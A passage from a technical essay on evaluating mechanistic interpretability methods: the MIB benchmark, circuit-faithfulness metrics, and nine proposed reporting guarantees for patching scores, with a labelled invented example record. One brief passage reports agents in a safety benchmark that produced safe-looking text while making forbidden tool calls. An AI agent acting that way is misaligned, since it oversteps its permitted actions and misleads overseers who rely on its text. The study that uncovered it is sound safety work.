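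The benchmark has made some comparisons much easier. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tests relevance patching by using its modified gradients in MIB's two best attribution methods, and takes the competing scores from the original MIB paper. Before MIB, researchers would normally have had to rerun the other methods to get those scores.

Edin and colleagues report that Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) achieves the best results so far on the circuit track. GIM addresses a form of self-repair inside a single attention head. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two tokens that carry the same information. If an experimenter suppresses its attention to one, softmax shifts the weight to the other and the output stays the same. The gradient for each token is therefore close to zero, although suppressing both would change the output, as in the OR circuit.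 In the backward pass, GIM recomputes softmax with a flatter distribution, which brings in tokens with different information and keeps the gradient from vanishing.

Their scores come from the public test set, so they lack the leaderboard's main safeguard, prompts hidden from outsiders. Other papers use only part of the benchmark. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses MIB's prompts for IOI and multiple-choice questions and reports CPR and CMD, but it also covers other models and describes its own prompts for a task about capital cities. A CPR on those prompts uses the same formula as a leaderboard CPR, but the two scores are not comparable.

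In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) object to CPR's reward for overshooting and to the linear size axis, which gives the step from 1% to 2% of the model as much weight as the step from 50% to 51%. Nearly every ranking has recovered the behaviour by 50%, so the second step provides little information about a method.

Seven of the nine circuit sizes in the shared task are at or below 10%, but they cover only a tenth of the axis, so they carry little weight in the CMD. By the trapezoidal rule, a method with a faithfulness of 0 below 10% and 1 from there on would have a CMD of about 0.07, better than several baseline scores. The random ranking's CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small is 0.75, which is what the rule gives if faithfulness is 0 at every tested size up to 50% and then rises linearly to 1 at the full model.

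Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose a circuit recognition score that plots circuit size on a logarithmic axis, so every doubling has the same width. The step from 1% to 2% is one of about ten doublings between 0.1% and 100%. In one of their examples, on subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, a curve that rises late and overshoots scored better on both CPR and CMD than one that rises early, but the early one scored better on the new metric.

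They also measure what happens when the experimenter patches the circuit itself instead of everything outside it. "Kill" is the resulting loss of the behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the loss from patching every candidate component. "Net" subtracts the average damage to other tasks:

$$\mathrm{Net} = \min(1, \mathrm{Kill}) - \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} \max(0, \mathrm{Kill}_j)$$

where $T$ is the set of other tasks. Suppose patching a circuit removes 90% of IOI and 50% of a second task but improves a third by 20%. The improvement counts as zero, so the average damage is 25% and the net score is 0.65. MIB's two measures would not detect the damage to the second task, because they only test whether the circuit can produce the target behaviour.

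On MIB's public test split, one untuned run of Vaidyanathan and colleagues' discovery method beat the published circuits of MAttr, a competing 2026 method, on kill, net and CMD. However, two of these three measures come from the same paper as the winning method.

### Causal variables

The second track tests methods for locating where a model stores an intermediate result, such as the carried 1 in an addition. An entrant submits a featuriser, a function that re-expresses an activation vector in new coordinates, and names the coordinates that hold the variable. The evaluation swaps those coordinates between two runs and counts how often the output changes as it should. Mueller and colleagues found that DAS did best, while sparse autoencoders, which learn without supervision to split activations into many rarely active features, generally did no better than the vector's original dimensions.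 In the shared task, one team added non-linear functions to DAS. Its simpler version raised average accuracy across layers from 58% to 70% for a city's country in Llama-3.1, but did not improve on DAS for the carried 1 (53% against 54%). Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible featuriser can find variables that the model doesn't contain, so these gains need further checks.

### What stays outside the benchmark

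MIB ranks discovery methods, but it doesn't make the circuits in earlier papers comparable, because CPR and CMD need a circuit at every size and most papers publish only one. A researcher can't convert the published 87% for Wang and colleagues' 26 heads into $f$. They could compute $f$ for those heads on MIB's prompts, but this would be a new experiment, using counterfactual values where the original used averages.

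The circuit track also measures just the logit difference, so its scores depend only on the logits of the two answer tokens. The misrankings that Geng and colleagues found in faithfulness scores can affect the areas under faithfulness curves too.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that MIB tests whether a method locates the right components, but not whether anyone can explain what those components do. The paper introduces a benchmark that tests AI agents on explaining circuits from InterpBench.

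Extending MIB to larger models or new tasks is harder than running it. Its largest initial model has 8 billion parameters, and computing limits already led Nikankin and colleagues to focus their paper on the three smaller models. New tasks need new pairs of prompts. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit analysis, identifies constructing well-formed pairs as the practical bottleneck that has largely confined circuit discovery to the same few tasks.

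## What a shared metric set would have to guarantee

MIB makes scores comparable by having every entrant run the same experiment. Most patching papers can't use a shared experiment because they study a new behaviour or model. They could still follow common rules about how to compute a score and what to publish with it.

### The case for common rules

The argument for such rules has three premises and a conclusion:

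1. A patching score depends on choices about the metric, the reference runs, the averaging and the intervention.
2. Research groups make these choices differently and often describe them incompletely.
3. Readers compare the scores anyway.
4. Some published comparisons are therefore unfounded.

The first premise has the most evidence. Miller and colleagues, for example, got scores below 0% and above 100% for the same IOI circuit by changing only the ablation.

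They also supply evidence for the second, since no two of the seven studies they tabulated used the same intervention. The problem is older than interpretability. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers from 1981 to 2024, most on natural language processing. Recurring complaints include inconsistent definitions, missing implementation details and metrics that researchers adopt out of habit despite known weaknesses.

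The support for the third premise comes from examples. Conmy and colleagues scored three search algorithms against reference circuits that were correct only for a different kind of ablation. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of how small networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A third study later concluded that both were partly right but that their methods made them impossible to compare. The two studies disagreed about explanations rather than percentages, so a shared metric alone might not have prevented the dispute.

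The case for disclosure is stronger than the case for uniformity. If authors publish their raw averages, readers can convert between normalisations, so experiments need to match only where no conversion exists, mainly in the intervention. Agreeing on the metric alone wouldn't be enough, since most pairs of explanations in Mahale's study still conflicted under the same metric.

### Nine guarantees

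Each of the failures described so far suggests something that a shared set of rules should guarantee:

1. A named quantity. Authors give the formula, the tokens that enter it and the position they score. Otherwise "normalised recovery" can mean three different things in three papers. Raw logits need particular care because their zero point is arbitrary. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that TransformerLens shifts them to an average of zero by default, so other software could report different logits for the same model.

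2. Stated reference runs. Authors say which runs count as 0 and 1 and publish the average metric in each. This prevents readers from comparing a 67% and an 88% that describe the same circuit.

3. A preserved sign. Authors don't clip scores, so negative components stay visible. When the gap between the reference runs is close to zero or has the wrong sign, they report no score. *CircuitKIT* already does this by marking such results as invalid.

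4. A fixed averaging rule, with a count of dropped prompts. The order of averaging and dividing turned the same three results into 86% or 383% in the earlier example. Dropping prompts matters too, as Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, show for two coding systems built on the same model. One submitted no answer to 50 of 500 tasks and the other to 4. The gap between them is 15.6 percentage points if missing answers count as failures and 13.3 if they don't count at all.

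5. A full intervention record. This covers Miller and colleagues' six settings, the corrupted prompts and the number of prompts behind any average. For attribution patching, it also names the estimator and the run that supplied the gradient. Without it, a reader couldn't tell why one ablation left the sports model guessing and another left it always wrong.

6. Uncertainty over prompts. Authors publish an interval and explain which variation it covers, as the checklist in *The Story is Not the Science* requires. An interval over prompts for a finished circuit doesn't cover the different circuits that a repeated search would find.

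7. A control comparison. Xu ablated a group of 25 heads spread over seven layers of Pythia 1B, which raised the loss by 2.69. Random groups of 25 heads from the same layers raised it by 1.47 on average, more than half as much. The first number alone would greatly overstate what was special about the group.

8. A check against a known mechanism. Authors run the same procedure on a small model with a known circuit and test whether the score also ranks damaged versions of that circuit correctly. This guards against every laboratory agreeing on a score that prefers the wrong circuit.

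9. Saved outputs. Authors publish enough of the model's output on each prompt for others to compute a different metric. A poor choice of metric then costs a few minutes of rescoring instead of a new experiment.

The first five let a reader judge whether two scores are comparable. Intervals and controls help show whether a difference between the scores is meaningful. Only the check against a known mechanism helps show whether the higher-scoring circuit is better, and it tests the method, not the individual result. A method that works on a tiny model may also fail on a large one.

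### Which outputs to save

The outputs worth saving depend on which metrics other people might want:

| Saved for each prompt and run | Metrics a reader can compute |
|---|---|
| Logits of the right and wrong answers | Logit difference |
| Also the log-sum-exp of all logits | Probability and log probability of either answer |
| Also the two largest logits and their tokens | Top-1 accuracy, margin over the strongest competitor |
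| All logits | KL divergence, top-k accuracy and any other metric of the next-token distribution |

The log-sum-exp, $L = \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$, is the logarithm of the softmax denominator. A token's log probability is its logit minus $L$, so once $L$ is known, the other tokens' logits aren't needed to compute it.

KL divergence has no such shortcut. Written in logits, the divergence from the clean run is

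$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_i p_i^{\mathrm{clean}} \left( z_i^{\mathrm{clean}} - z_i^{\mathrm{patched}} \right) + L^{\mathrm{patched}} - L^{\mathrm{clean}}$$

The sum includes the patched logit of every token. Two patches can therefore agree on all the saved summary values and still differ in KL divergence:

| | "Mary" | "John" | "the" | "them" | KL from clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
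| Patch A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.126 |
| Patch B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.236 |

If both patched runs have the same log-sum-exp, they have the same values in the first three rows of the previous table. Patch B has almost twice the divergence because it also swaps the probabilities of "the" and "them".

An experimenter could compute the KL divergence during the experiment and save only that one number per run. But this fixes the reference distribution, so nobody could later calculate the divergence from the corrupted run instead.

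For Zhang and Nanda's sweep of 72,000 patched runs, the seven values in the first three rows would need about 2 megabytes, compared with 14.5 gigabytes for all the logits. A compromise is to save the log-sum-exp and the logits of the 100 tokens most likely in the clean run, which would take about 29 megabytes. Treating the remaining tokens as one gives a lower bound on the KL divergence, because merging tokens cannot increase it. The bound can be loose. In the example, merging "the" and "them" would give both patches the same bound, 0.126.

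When a task has several plausible answers, a shared metric set needs the logits of all of them. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) checks whether the circuit and the full model rank the same answer highest in a fixed list of candidates. It reports agreement separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. Anyone could apply this test to an older study if they had its saved logits for every candidate. Logits for two answers would be enough only if the list had two entries.

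Masters and colleagues provide evidence that rescoring can change conclusions. They work on AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. They kept published outputs fixed and changed only the scoring rule:

- On MLE-Bench, a benchmark of data science competitions, the same submissions passed 34.2% of the time if the standard was an above-median result and 13.3% if it was a gold medal.
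- On τ-bench, which tests tool use, different graders moved scores by up to 16.9 percentage points and reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
- On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the scores moved by only 0.6 points.

Agent runs leave more room for interpretation than a single next-token prediction, so these gaps don't transfer to patching. The same procedure can still be used for patching, and it is easier because the outputs are much smaller.

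Saved outputs also help researchers answer questions the original authors didn't ask. Masters and colleagues found 4,855 responses with safe text in the published data of a safety benchmark, but in 1,002 of these the agent had made a forbidden tool call.

### A completed record

This is what a record could look like for one patch on IOI. All the results are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and component | GPT-2 small, head 8.6, chosen from a sweep on separate prompts |
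| Prompts | 500 generated sentences; none dropped, including 4 on which the clean run prefers the wrong name |
| Corrupted prompts | The same sentences with the other name as the giver |
| Intervention | Denoising; whole output of one head; values from the matching clean run; all token positions; patches the head and nothing outside it |
| Metric | Logit of the clean prompt's answer minus logit of the other name, at the final token |
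| Average logit difference | Corrupted −3.20, patched −1.55, clean 3.40 |
| Normalised effect | 0.25, with the corrupted run as 0 and the clean run as 1; no clipping |
| Averaging | Average over prompts, then divide; median of the individual effects 0.24 |
| Uncertainty | 0.23 to 0.27 (95% bootstrap interval over prompts) |
| Log probability, right name | Corrupted −4.20, patched −3.00, clean −0.70 |
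| Log probability, wrong name | Corrupted −1.00, patched −1.45, clean −4.10 |
| KL divergence from clean | Corrupted 1.6, patched 0.9 |
| Control | Same patch on 99 other heads, picked at random; 2 had an effect of 0.25 or more |
| Known mechanism | Same code on a small InterpBench model: AUROC 0.86 |
| Saved outputs | Seven summary values per prompt and run, including the control runs; all logits for the clean, corrupted and patched runs |

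The normalised effect is (−1.55 + 3.20) / (3.40 + 3.20) = 0.25. For the same patch, a group that uses the plain ratio would publish −1.55 / 3.40, or −46%, one that uses the log probability of the right name would publish 34%, and one that uses KL divergence would publish 44%. With the record, a reader can see that all four numbers describe the same result.

The patch raised the log probability of the right name by 1.20 and lowered that of the wrong name by 0.45, so it didn't work mainly by damaging the wrong answer. This helps to rule out a false positive. Compared with the random heads in the control, the patched head is unusual but not unique. The earlier formula for random networks, applied to random heads, gives a p-value of (1 + 2) / (99 + 1), or 0.03.

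All but the last three entries come from runs the experimenter would make anyway. The control adds 49,500 patched runs, which take little compute on GPT-2 small. If the experimenter has already swept over all heads on these prompts, the control needs no new runs.

### What existing proposals cover

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend keeping results in one large table, with a row for each patching experiment and a column for each metric. This works well for a researcher who remembers what each row was, but other readers also need columns for the intervention, the reference runs and the prompts.

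Other proposals concern how to interpret several metrics together. Xu suggests checking first whether all of them moved in the expected direction, then looking at the logit of the correct token, then accuracy, and finally loss. Checking direction first is a good rule, and it revealed the group of heads in OLMoE whose removal improved the model's predictions. For the second step, a logit difference would be safer because it cancels any fall shared by both tokens' logits, and such a fall probably explains most of Xu's largest result. Accuracy has problems too. In one of Xu's tests, it fell from 1% to 0.25%, or from 20 correct answers to 5 on 2,000 prompts. Xu presents the scheme as an observation that needs further study.

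Fixing the order in advance would at least stop authors from promoting whichever metric looks best. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* goes further with a three-stage pipeline called Predict-Intervene-Validate. Researchers first register a prediction and test it on models they haven't examined. Then they intervene at different strengths, with controls. Finally, they test whether the claim itself holds under new conditions, without adjusting any settings.

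Bugaud tried the pipeline on small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. The prediction held up well on 300 new networks, with an AUROC of 0.97, while 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed their registered thresholds. That rejection rate is encouraging because it suggests that the thresholds were not trivial to meet. But the pipeline is meant for claims about populations of models, and 300 language models are far harder to train than 300 small networks. A claim about GPT-2 small concerns a single model, so the prediction stage would have to use new prompts or tasks. Registration is still possible in that case, as Mahale registered the main experiment on GPT-2 small with a timestamped entry in a public code repository.

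Mechanistic Validity focuses more on what a researcher may conclude from a measurement. It groups about 27 criteria under five types of validity: construct, internal, external, measurement and interpretive. Its *Design Principles* reject any single summary score, because two circuits with the same score can be supported by quite different kinds of evidence. The framework gives a verdict instead. Most work on one model and one task should get "causally suggestive" or "mechanistically supported", and "validated" requires evidence of all five types.

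This is a useful safeguard against overstating a result, but a common record is still needed because two auditors can apply the criteria only if they know what the experiment measured. In one of the framework's own examples, a researcher interpreting a score of 0.48 for one MLP layer needs the scores for random vectors, an untrained model and other tasks, and the rate at which the result replicates across random seeds.

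*CircuitKIT* comes closest to implementing these guarantees in software. It preserves signs, compares a circuit with random and weight-based selections of the same size, and stores the task, model, search algorithm and settings in one file. It also checks the dataset before the search begins, including whether the model answers correctly often enough. But the file contains the components' importance scores, not the model's outputs, so a reader couldn't use it to rescore a circuit with another metric. The software also sets the corrupted run's score to 0 even when it replaces activations with averages or zeros, so an empty circuit may not score 0.

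Shared software also has to work. Mahale found that one of the seven search objectives in another public library didn't run on that library's own standard task.

The rollout cards that Masters and colleagues propose for agent research are the closest match for saved outputs. A card contains the full record of each run, the rule that turned the runs into a score, and a list of everything that the rule left out. Most patching papers lack such a list when they filter prompts. Masters and colleagues found a similar omission when they audited 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models. None reported the number of failed or skipped runs next to the main score. A card makes the choice of metric visible, but Masters and colleagues acknowledge that it can't prevent authors from choosing a favourable one.

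### Does the metric belong to the question?

One objection to a shared metric set is that the right metric depends on what the researcher wants to know. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a researcher looking for the components that control a name mover head in IOI might measure how much attention that head pays to the indirect object. Any metric of the model's output would isolate the effect on that head less well. Refusals, reward scores and answers with several tokens also need their own metrics.

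The objection rules out making one metric the headline result of every paper. It is much weaker against requiring authors to publish a few common values alongside their preferred metric. The researcher who measures attention has already run the patched model, so recording the logits of the two names takes almost no extra work.

Some studies cannot report a value on the common metrics. A reward model outputs a score instead of a distribution over tokens, so it has no logit difference or KL divergence over tokens. A study of a reward model can still state its reference runs and publish raw rewards, but nobody should expect its percentages to match those from a language model.

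In response to the related worry that standards restrict research, Lan and colleagues want guidelines to cover only the minimum, and they want the community to remove any that turn out to be arbitrary. This doesn't settle the matter, because researchers may disagree about what the minimum is. Their precedent from biology, MIAME, is more persuasive. This 2001 standard for experiments that measure the activity of many genes at once lists the information authors must report so that others can interpret, reproduce and compare their results.

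### Would researchers optimise for the metric?

Researchers will optimise for any metric that decides which papers succeed, and this could produce shortcuts like the hidden pathways in Liu and Chen's test. Dhar and colleagues list overfitting to leaderboards among the long-standing concerns in their field.

However, leaving the metric open allows another kind of optimisation that is harder to detect. An author who tests three metrics, each with a 5% false positive rate, and reports only the best result has up to a 15% chance of reporting a false positive. Naming one metric in advance keeps that chance at 5%.

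Saved outputs add some protection against shortcuts, because critics can score a circuit with metrics that the people who found it didn't optimise. But metrics computed from the same ablated runs can all be wrong in the same way, as those of Geng and colleagues were, so a method that exploits the ablation could score well on all of them. Testing the finished circuit under a second type of ablation is a better defence, and keeping the test prompts hidden helps prevent memorisation.

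Mechanistic Validity argues that its framework can't be gamed because more evidence of one type never makes up for a missing type. This rule prevents one way of gaming it, but researchers could still pick the easiest acceptable test within each type.

### Don't good metrics agree anyway?

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, where researchers test components one at a time to form a hypothesis, from confirmatory patching, where they patch many components together to test a proposed circuit. They argue that the metric matters less for confirmatory patching because the answer should be close to yes or no, and all metrics should agree on it. If they're right, a shared metric set would be useful mainly for exploration.

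Metrics agree when a circuit reproduces the full model's output exactly, because its logit difference, probability and accuracy all match the model's and its KL divergence is 0. Real circuits fall short of this. Wang and colleagues' circuit had 87% of the full model's logit difference, and metrics can disagree when recovery is partial. For example, a circuit with half the model's logit difference can still match the model's accuracy on every prompt. Even when metrics agree, they can all rank the worse circuit higher, and they can't show that a circuit would fail under another type of ablation.

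Checking whether metrics agree is still a useful test. If a circuit scores 0.98 on logit difference and 0.60 on KL divergence, it is probably missing something that affects other tokens. Readers can notice this only if the paper reports both scores.

### The common core and what each task adds

These replies suggest a small set of requirements for every paper, and others that depend on the paper's claim. Every paper should provide the metric's formula, the raw averages in the reference runs, signed scores, the averaging rule, the number of dropped prompts, the full intervention record, an interval over prompts and the saved outputs. Papers on models that predict tokens should also provide the separate log probabilities of the right and wrong answers, where these exist, and the KL divergence from the clean run. The logit difference can be calculated from the two log probabilities. Apart from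 storage, meeting these shared requirements adds very little to the original experiment.

Controls should be required for any claim that particular components matter. The check against a known mechanism is most important for new search methods and new metrics. A paper that applies an established method could cite an existing check if it uses the same ablation and settings.

A claim about a circuit should also include the circuit's size. Heimersheim and Nanda consider recovering 80% of the performance with 1% of the components more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%. Comparing performance alone would reverse that order.

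Researchers can then add whatever task-specific metrics their work requires. A study of refusals might add a success rate over complete responses, and one of chart reading might add the log probability of a whole number. Authors should label these as additions and define them as precisely as the common metrics. If several groups adopt the same addition, it could join the core metrics for that task, with an agreed set of prompts and corrupted partners.
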